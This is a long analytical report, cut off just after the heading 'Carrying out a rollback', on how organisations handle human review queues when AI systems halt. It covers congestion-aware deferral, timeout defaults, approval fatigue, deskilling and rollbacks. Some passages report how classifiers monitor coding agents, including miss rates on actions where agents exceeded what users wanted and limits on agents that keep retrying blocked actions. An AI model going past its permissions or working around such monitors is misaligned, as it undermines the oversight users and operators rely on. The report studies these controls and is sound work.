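Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often these employees help the vehicles, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate utilisation. Waymo also withheld its ratios of operators to vehicles as confidential business information. At the San Francisco hearing, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

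The companies' replies still describe what happens when nobody answers. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck should remain safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they have too much to do, it calls in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars early is sensible because it limits future requests while staff can still handle the current ones.

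Waymo says in its letter that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. If so, the cars depend on people less than the number of requests suggests. But Waymo is describing its own average performance and gives no figures. During a blackout, the share of requests that cars resolve alone could fall sharply, because the same unfamiliar condition affects all of them.

Waymo's staffing method raises a similar problem. The company bases its staffing on request rates by city and time of day and on projected trips and mileage. It reports fewer requests per mile as the cars improve, and says staffing will change accordingly. A company that cuts staff as its average request rate falls will have fewer people to handle a surge. Smith argues that emergency plans should explicitly consider overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and should involve local officials.

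Fatigue could reduce capacity further. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks, while Tesla describes about seven and a half hours of active work per shift. Neither company gives response times by hour of the shift, so fatigue's effect on their queues is unknown.

Answers must be correct as well as fast. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The office found no federal standards for remote assistance. A California law, AB 1777, covers how driverless vehicles must deal with first responders, and San Francisco officials told Waymo they expect it to follow the law's rules for emergency scenes. These rules could keep cars away from a fire, but they don't ensure that somebody answers the cars' requests.

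### Asking people less often when the queue is long

Most systems that refer cases to people use a fixed rule, such as sending every answer below 80% confidence to a reviewer. The rule stays the same whether the reviewer has two cases waiting or two hundred. In research on congestion-aware deferral, the decision to refer a case depends on the length of the queue as well as the case itself.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, studies this for social media. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In the paper's model, an AI system immediately keeps or removes each post, decides whether to send it to a review queue, and chooses which post reviewers see next. Reviewers can reverse the decision to keep or remove a post,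 but the effects of a mistake accumulate until they do or people stop viewing the post.

The rule weighs the benefit of reviewing a post against the delay it would cause for others. For a post of type *k*, *r* is the expected loss per period without review, ℓ is the number of periods for which people view the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The system sends the post to reviewers if

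β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where β sets how much weight to give the possible loss. At the bank, rℓ could be the expected cost in euros of leaving a refund to the assistant. With β at 0.5, a refund with an expected cost of €4 would join the queue only if no more than two similar refunds were waiting. One with an expected cost of €40 could join behind as many as 20. The queue therefore can't grow indefinitely, and its places go to the cases where review is worth most.

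Lykouris and Weng measure success by regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised plan that allocates reviewers well and has no waiting within each planning period. If the system decides everything alone or sends everything to people, regret can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, the upper bound on regret grows only with the square root of that time, so quadrupling the time would at most double the bound. They prove that no deterministic rule can do fundamentally better.

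They also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two. Their rule kept regret close to zero, while five methods that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing, but it used expected numbers rather than the actual queue. A bank would also do better to check its live queue than to rely on a staffing plan.

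The system also has to learn from the reviewers, who see only the posts it sends them. In another simulation, a simpler learning method never sent any posts of one type for review, although 95% of them were harmful, so it never received the reviews that would have corrected it. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving one place in the queue for a post the system could learn from. A bank under pressure could make the same mistake if it stopped checking small refunds altogether.

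Two later papers extend the idea. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model an AI system whose reliability changes over time. As in the earlier work, the system should refer fewer cases when the queue is long, but it should refer more when its reliability falls. These rules conflict in the circumstances that might lead to a halt, because a failing system creates more work for reviewers who may already be behind. Wang and Rachev prove that when workload and unreliability are together high enough, no rule can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

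That limit gives an operator a reason to halt a system or turn work away before the queue grows too long to clear. But to apply the model, the operator has to know how unreliable the system currently is, which may be the hardest thing to find out after a sudden fault.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply congestion-aware deferral to language models. Their system has a signal of the model's confidence, such as how many of several answers to the same question agree, and gradually learns how accurate the model is at each level. It should send a question to an expert if the model's accuracy is below

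1 − M/E

where E is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of asking the expert, including the extra delay for later questions. Suppose a wrong answer costs the bank €40. If asking a reviewer costs €4 when the queue is empty, the threshold is 90%, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right goes to the reviewer. If a long queue raises the cost to €20, the threshold falls to 50% and the assistant answers alone.

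Until the model's accuracy is known, the system assumes the worst accuracy that the evidence allows and refers more questions to reviewers. This takes up their time, but their answers show where the model is reliable. Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical questions with Qwen language models. In a comparison over 50,000 medical questions, accounting for the queue didn't help when experts finished each case before the next round, but it was essential when they worked more slowly and a queue formed.

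These results are promising for systems that are still running. They come from theory, simulations and question sets, and Lykouris and Weng assume that human reviewers are always right, as do Saketos and colleagues. The rules also require an automatic answer for every case they don't send to a reviewer. A simple program might supply that answer for small refunds if the bank has halted only its refund tool. But if the bank has halted the whole assistant and has no other system, the rules can shorten the queue only by turning customers away.

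Sending those customers elsewhere helps only if the other route has enough capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* gives anyone who exceeds its cap a separate, costlier route into the review queue, and warns that a second queue will form if the identity checks on that route can't keep up. The bank would have the same problem if it cut its telephone staff and then told everyone in the chat window to call instead.

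## What happens to cases that nobody reviews in time

After an eight-hour halt, the bank's reviewers would still have 480 cases waiting. By the time they reach the last one, some customers will have given up, and some decisions will come too late to help. A queued case's final condition is called its terminal state. If the bank sets a deadline, it also needs a timeout default, the outcome that applies automatically if no reviewer has decided by then.

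An unreviewed refund request can end in seven ways.

| Terminal state | Who bears the cost | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Waits without limit | The customer, and later the reviewer who opens an out-of-date request | An open case with no decision |
| Expires as refused | Customers with valid claims | A refusal that may look like a reviewer's decision |
| Expires as approved | The bank, if the claim was false | A payment with no reviewer's name beside it |
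| Passes to a more senior person | The manager, and everyone else waiting for the manager | Two names and the time of the transfer |
| Returns to the requester | The customer, who has to start again | A closed case, and perhaps a new one elsewhere |
| Another machine decides | Whoever its errors affect | Its decision, sometimes with a reason |
| Drops out unnoticed | The customer, who may not know | Nothing, or a case that looks finished |

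Passing a case to a manager or back to the customer leaves the refund unsettled and starts another wait, which needs its own deadline.

### Waiting without limit

Some popular tools for building AI agents set no time limit on waiting for a person's answer unless the developer adds one. When an agent built with LangGraph needs an answer, the framework saves the agent's state and "waits indefinitely", according to its maker, LangChain. OpenAI's Agents SDK behaves similarly. A developer can answer some requests and leave others, but the unanswered ones pause the run again, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, which describes no expiry.

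Waiting costs the operator little because the saved run doesn't need a server, but a late answer can cause problems. Someone at the bank may have already refunded the order by telephone, so LangChain advises developers to check prices, stock and policies again after a long pause before the agent changes anything. LangGraph also restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so the approval could cause a second payment if that step had already sent one without an idempotency key.

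The software may also have changed during the wait. For long approvals, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run and keeping two versions of the SDK installed side by side.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists approval processes without time limits as a common mistake, because the agent's work stalls whenever reviewers are unavailable. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends setting a deadline and passing the request to someone else if it is missed. An unlimited wait can still be reasonable for work that nobody needs soon, such as tidying old files, as long as someone occasionally checks the open requests.

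### Refusing or approving at the deadline

Suppliers' examples set very different deadlines. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* times out after five minutes, while the expense approval in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* waits up to seven days. These are sample values, so a developer who copies one gets a deadline that isn't based on how long the request can safely wait.

When nobody reviews a case in time, the usual default is to refuse the action. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, going to management or falling back to a safe outcome, which typically means blocking the action. For authorised cybersecurity work, such as testing a company's defences, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* repeats this advice and also tells them to keep audit logs. Refusal makes sense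 here because security tests can usually wait a day, but an action against the wrong computer may be impossible to undo. It would be a bad default for the bank's account freezes.

In August 2026, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI described a stricter rule for its own research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Automated monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the more capable Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it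 covers.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so an unclear case ends in a pause. That pause could come an hour after the monitoring surfaces the activity, because OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes and the teams then have another 30 minutes to investigate.

The rule also depends on somebody responding to the alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) likewise describes a pause that the teams carry out themselves. OpenAI doesn't mention an automatic stop if all three teams miss the alert, so the rule isn't quite a timeout default. An automatic pause that staff could cancel would cover missed alerts, but false alarms would then stop work whenever staff were slow to respond. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for false alarms or missed deadlines, so outsiders can't tell which would be the larger problem.

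A missed deadline can also count as approval. Under Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation, Regulation (EC) No 139/2004, a merger is deemed cleared if the European Commission has not decided by the legal deadline, normally 25 working days in the first stage. This protects the companies from an indefinite wait, but their competitors and customers bear the risk that a harmful merger goes through. The Commission can limit that risk by opening an in-depth investigation before the deadline if it has serious doubts. The same default would be much riskier for a bank with 480 unopened cases, because its reviewers would not have looked at any of them for problems.

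### When another machine decides

A second AI system can review cases in place of a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode in which a separate model, called a classifier, checks actions that might otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature. These AI reviewers are available at any hour, but they also make mistakes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Fifty-two is a small sample, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, larger test in which the classifier still missed 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

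When the classifier blocks an action, the refusal goes back to the agent, usually with a reason, so that it can look for a safer way to do the task. This limits the harm from a mistaken refusal, but an agent could keep making unacceptable requests indefinitely. Claude Code and Codex therefore both limit repeated refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

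An unattended run has no user to ask, so Anthropic's original design ended the run when it reached either limit. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the action is blocked but the run continues. This saves most of the work that ending the run would waste. However, a developer can easily see that a run ended early but may not notice a missing step in a finished one, so the final report needs to list every blocked action.

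Anthropic also lets developers avoid waiting for approval. In a mode called dontAsk, Claude Code immediately refuses any action that would normally need a person's approval, unless the developer approved it in advance. In recent versions, unattended runs do much the same if nobody has chosen a mode. Immediate refusal works well only if the developer has correctly predicted what the task will need.

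Automated reviews can also end without a verdict. If Anthropic's server is responsible for checking an action and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. It can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

### Cases that disappear from the record

When a request is refused because nobody answered, the refusal doesn't show whether the action was safe. Codex includes this point in the message its agent receives after a timeout. But *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, before a fix in April 2026, the interface showed users timeouts and refusals identically. Operators then looked for mistakes in their policies when the cause was a slow network or an overloaded service. The same confusion could do more damage at the bank if its fraud checks treated an expired refund request as a rejected one.

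Claude Code still has a smaller gap of this kind. If a separate safety check rejects the classifier's own request, or the classifier's response is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action without the usual notification or an entry in the list of recent blocks. The user may have trouble finding out why a step is missing.

An AI agent's session can end while it is waiting for a reviewer. On AWS's AgentCore Runtime, a program that waits in the same thread that handles the platform's health checks stops responding to them, and the platform ends the session after 15 minutes without a response. If a reviewer approves the action an hour later, the agent may no longer be running. AWS advises developers to run the wait in a separate thread so that the program can keep responding.

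AWS also recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the proposed action, the decision and any escalation. For an expired case, the bank should also log the deadline, the default it applied and a note that no person made the decision. It should also check that the number of open cases equals arrivals minus decisions. If the system shows 470 open cases after the eight-hour halt instead of 480, ten customers' cases are missing and the bank has to look for them.

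### Facebook and YouTube in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, two large companies lost much of their human review capacity at once and chose different defaults for cases that nobody reviewed in time. Their systems have changed a lot since, so the figures are out of date, but few other examples show the consequences at this scale.

Facebook sent its content reviewers home in March 2020 and relied more heavily on technology, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020). The reviewers couldn't check very graphic material at home. Facebook acknowledged in its *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that it had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury, and on fewer involving child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. It prioritized the most harmful material, such as live videos.

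On Facebook, actions on suicide and self-injury content fell 46%, from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second. The loss of reviewers may not explain the whole drop. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports 5 million for the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline from that quarter came before or just as the reviewers left. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists a later change to the data for this category.

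These figures count the posts Facebook acted on. Facebook separately estimates how much harmful content people still saw, as the share of all views that go to forbidden content. The Next Web (2020) reported that Facebook couldn't produce this estimate for violent and graphic posts that quarter because it had concentrated on removing harmful content. The shortage of reviewers therefore also made it harder for Facebook to measure the shortage's effects.

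YouTube let its technology remove more videos, and took down over 11 million in the second quarter, compared with 6.1 million in the first. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* calls this the most it had ever removed in a quarter. The company said it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and chose too much. For violent extremism and child safety, it removed about three times as many videos as in the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

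Facebook's viewers were more likely to come across some kinds of harmful post, while at YouTube more of the harm fell on people whose acceptable videos were removed. Those people relied on appeals to get mistakes corrected. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals, although users could still say that they disagreed. YouTube expected more appeals and added resources to handle them. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, as did the amount of content YouTube restored.

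Owners appealed fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals, but the removals they didn't appeal weren't necessarily correct. Some owners may not have noticed the removal or known how to appeal, and others may not have cared, since 42% of the removed videos had no views.

The bank should also be careful about treating silence as agreement. Suppose it refuses all 600 refund requests that arrive in a day and one customer in ten appeals. Its reviewers then have 60 cases instead of 600, so the queue statistics look very good. But the other 540 customers go without their money, even though most of their claims were valid.

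### Choosing a default by expected loss

For small, routine payments, the bank can compare the average cost of each default. Let *p* be the probability that a refund request is fraudulent, *L* the amount the bank loses by paying a fraudulent one, and *C* the cost of refusing a valid one. Approving without review costs *pL* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The bank should approve if

pL < (1 − p)C

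In this example, an €80 refund request has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, and each wrong refusal costs €15. Approving the request loses €1.60 on average (0.02 × €80), while refusing it loses €14.70 (0.98 × €15). Approval is cheaper until the chance of fraud reaches about 16% (15/95) or, at a 2% chance of fraud, until the refund reaches €735.

The bank can compare these losses with the cost of asking a reviewer, given earlier as €4 with an empty queue and €20 with a long one. If reviewers are always right, the cheapest choices are as follows.

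| Refund | Loss if approved | Loss if refused | Cheapest with an empty queue | Cheapest with a long queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €1.60 | €14.70 | Approve | Approve |
| €400 | €8.00 | €14.70 | Review | Approve |
| €1,000 | €20.00 | €14.70 | Review | Refuse |

A single deadline rule for all refunds would therefore give the wrong result for some. Small refunds don't need to be in the review queue, and leaving them out gives reviewers more time for the others.

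The method assumes that the bank knows the probabilities. Its 2% estimate of fraud probably comes from ordinary days, but the bank may have halted the assistant because someone was tampering with it. If the chance of fraud rises to 20%, approving an €80 refund loses €16 on average and refusing it loses €12, so refusing becomes the better default. Fraudsters may also learn that small claims go through unchecked after the deadline. A daily limit on unreviewed payments would cap the losses while the bank checks whether its estimate still holds.

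The bank also has to use comparable costs and count everyone's. Most of the €15 falls on the customer, who has to complain, wait and perhaps borrow money. If the bank counted only €1 for handling the complaint, refusal would appear to cost €0.98 and look cheaper than approval, so the calculation would favour the bank at its customers' expense.

Finally, the method assumes that money can compensate for each mistake. That is roughly true of an €80 refund for most people, whom the bank can repay with an apology, but much less true of wrongful demands for money from people on benefits, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system. The average loss can be low even when some people have already missed their rent because of a mistake.

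## How well people judge when the work comes back to them

The comparison of defaults assumed that a reviewer who closes a case has judged it correctly. But reviewers can empty a queue by clicking "approve" or "refuse" without considering the cases. The bank's statistics would then look excellent, with no backlog, short waits and a reviewer's name beside every decision.

The share of correct decisions might not show whether reviewers are checking the requests. If 2% of a bank's refund requests are fraudulent, a reviewer who approves every request unread is right 98% of the time but catches no fraud. The bank therefore needs to know what share of the fraudulent requests its reviewers catch.

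Reviewers may miss fraud because they have too little time, approve out of habit, or are out of practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats fatigue from repeated requests and loss of skill as separate problems. Extra staff would give reviewers more time, but even rested reviewers with enough time can still approve out of habit.

### Too little time

The American health insurer Cigna provides an extreme example, although it used simple software rather than AI. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match, and otherwise a company doctor signs the refusal.

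In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with about 30,000 hours at the bank's six minutes per case. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 refusals at a time in about ten seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled, and any incentive this created would have been to work faster.

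Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Doctors can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with a different code. Cigna also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

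But the reply gives no other figure for the time they spent, and the 94% covers claims the software paid, not those a doctor was supposed to check. Many of the refusals may still have been correct, because matching codes could be a good rule for cheap tests. In that case the software made the decision and the doctor's signature added very little. If the bank trusts a rule enough to refuse refunds in a second, it should record those refusals as automatic.

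A halt can unintentionally create the same time pressure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If a clinic cut its radiologists' hours to match and then lost the AI, they would have to do nearly 80% more reading per hour (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79).

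### Approving out of habit

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they don't approve everything, although they may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another.

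An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when they had little time to tire. Rest breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving commands, or cared less because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making its automated check the default, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

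The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Also requiring a tester's approval would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that halts such a check and relies on people alone could lose most of its protection while still appearing to review everything.

Too many permission requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

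Habits may also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to shared software projects. Across 11,429 reviews in seven months, they approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

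Better AI-written code could explain some of this. The programming agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which fits declining scrutiny.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much, can affect even a reviewer's first case of the day. In a review, Sánchez describes studies in which doctors became much less accurate when an AI system's suggestions were wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled doctors who had received AI training. Sánchez treats these findings as early signals because they come from single studies or studies with limited designs.

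After a halt, the assistant's recommendations may still appear beside the open cases. The bank should hide them until the reviewer has reached a decision, particularly if it halted the assistant for giving bad advice.

### Out of practice

People who stop doing a task may get worse at it, an effect called deskilling. The most cited recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

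*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

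The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time, such as workload, could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall could therefore be due to hurried examinations rather than lost skill, but the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

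The patients also differed between the two periods, though the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

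A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

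The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone.

The first day after a sudden halt probably resembles the Polish situation more closely, since people have just lost the AI's help. The Norwegian figures average all the colonoscopies each doctor did after the AI was removed, up to 260, so a brief drop at the start might not show up.

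Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, attention might recover faster than a lost skill would. The bank could have a more basic problem, because its four reviewers normally see only the unusual cases and may never have learned to handle the routine ones.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Reviewers could judge better if they were asked less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 cases perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The cases were 125 actions by a programming agent, many of them chosen to be difficult. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the reviewer saw all 125 actions and 42% when the reviewer saw only the 64% that an automated check rated riskiest.

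Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows what could happen but not how many questions are too many. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this either, because it didn't compare people who received few requests with people who received many.

The bank can at least avoid asking reviewers the same question repeatedly. If the shop in the earlier example charges 200 customers twice, reviewing each refund separately takes 20 hours at six minutes each. Two reviewers could instead spend an hour each checking the shop's payment records, then approve every refund that matches a confirmed double charge. Two people should check because a mistake would affect many customers at once.

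### Test cases with known answers

The bank can measure how much fraud its reviewers catch by mixing invented fraudulent requests into the queue. Anthropic's experiment was similar. It changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. The bank would likewise have to make sure that it never pays an invented refund.

The bank would need a fair number of these tests. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If the reviewer catches 90 out of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. Making one case in 20 a test adds about 5% more work, so the bank should collect most of its results on ordinary days and use only a few tests during a halt.

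Test cases also need clear right answers, because a case on which sensible people disagree won't show which reviewers were paying attention. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, each time with a different attitude to risk, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. Real reviewers might agree more or less.

Anthropic used its planted commands to measure attention but did not test whether regular planted cases improve it. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and giving long runs of approvals a second check, but tested neither.

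### How a minimum review time changes staffing

The bank could also set a minimum review time, the shortest time in which a competent reviewer can open the case, check the order and payment records, and reach a decision. It could estimate this by timing reviewers on test cases and finding how short a review can be before they start to miss fraud.

The earlier formula for utilisation then gives the size of the team. If λ cases arrive per hour, each needs at least *t* minutes, and the bank wants utilisation no higher than ρ, it needs

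c = λt/(60ρ)

reviewers, rounded up. The table uses a utilisation of 0.8. The 30 cases are the bank's hourly refunds and freezes, and the 100 are all its requests.

| Minimum time per case | Most cases per reviewer per hour | Reviewers for 30 cases an hour | Reviewers for 100 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 7 | 21 |
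| 15 minutes | 4 | 10 | 32 |

The bank's four reviewers can keep up with refunds and freezes when each case takes six minutes. But if someone has tampered with the assistant, reviewers may have to check every request against the payment system's own records. If that takes ten minutes, they can finish only 24 of the 30 cases that arrive each hour. If the statistics show that they finished all 30, they averaged at most eight minutes per case and must have skipped part of the check. The bank should let the six cases they can't reach wait, or apply its timeout default to them.

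At two minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 claims would have occupied about 31 doctors full-time for two months, assuming 320 working hours per doctor. At 1.2 seconds each, they took less than a third of one doctor's time over the same period.

A minimum review time makes rushing harder, but a reviewer can still leave a case open and look away, so the bank still needs test cases. The time between a request's arrival and its approval is an even poorer guide to how carefully it was reviewed. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, probably because requests spent longer waiting.

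### Practice without the AI

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The proposal is sensible, but the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it. Because the centres switched the AI on and off by date, their doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies, or 47%, without it, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, doing almost half the work unaided did not prevent it. But if the heavier workload was the cause, the study provides little evidence about whether practising without AI helps.

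Practice may work better if people also learn how well they did. The bank could give each reviewer a regular shift of ordinary refunds and freezes without the assistant's suggestions, include some test cases, and go over any they missed with them afterwards. The bank would also learn how long routine cases take by hand, which it needs to know to set a realistic minimum.

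## Going back to the last certified version

If last month's version of the assistant was reliable, the bank could run it again and answer all 100 requests an hour at normal speed, which four reviewers can't do. A rollback usually restores the last certified version, the most recent complete configuration that passed the checks required for its use.

A rollback can take minutes if the bank has prepared for it. It can also bring back old faults or create new ones, because the bank's other systems have changed since the old version last ran.

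### What the certificate covers

A version of the assistant includes everything that determines what it does, although people often use the word to mean only the model. It has six parts: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions the assistant receives before every conversation), the tools, the documents it looks up, the filters that screen requests and replies, and settings such as the largest refund it may pay. If the bank tested all six together, its certificate covers only that combination, or bundle.

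Suppose an update in September changed all six parts. Each part then has an old and a new version, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible bundles, and the bank has tested two of them. If its staff restore only the old weights, they are running one of the 62 bundles the bank hasn't tested. The new prompt might, for instance, leave out a warning that only the old model needed.

Vehicle regulators take a similarly broad view. In Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates, the UN (2021) defines an update to include changes to configuration parameters.

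A certificate covers a version only for a stated use. Passing tests on questions about transfer fees does not show that a version can pay refunds. The bank should record the permitted use beside the version number, where whoever has to choose a rollback will see it.

### Internal tests and a regulator's approval

At the bank, "certified" means that the bank's own staff tested the bundle. They can do that quickly, but a gap in their tests may have let both the old and new versions pass. A regulator's assessment is more independent, but it limits which versions a company can roll back to, since the company may not be free to run one that the regulator hasn't authorised.

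The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can describe future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The plan lists the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts of the plan.

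Under such a plan, the FDA assesses the original device directly, but for later versions it assesses only the testing method. After three updates, the last certified version may be one that nobody at the FDA has examined. That version still has legal standing if the manufacturer followed the plan. If the manufacturer departed from it, a significant change probably needs a new application, and selling the changed device may be illegal.

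Under the testing rules, the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This prevents a slow decline in which every version is only slightly worse than the one before. It also helps with rollbacks, because the manufacturer has recent test results for two versions it might return to. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change.

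The guidance gives much less detail on returning to an earlier version after a release. In an appendix of example questions, the FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer could answer with a single sentence. A good answer would name the fault rate that triggers the rollback, the version to restore and the person who decides.

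Hospitals with the same product may also have to go back to different versions, because a plan can allow devices to adapt to local patients or equipment. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data on an updated model and tell patients about important differences. After a rollback, the same question applies to patients whose results came from the faulty version.

### Carrying out a rollback

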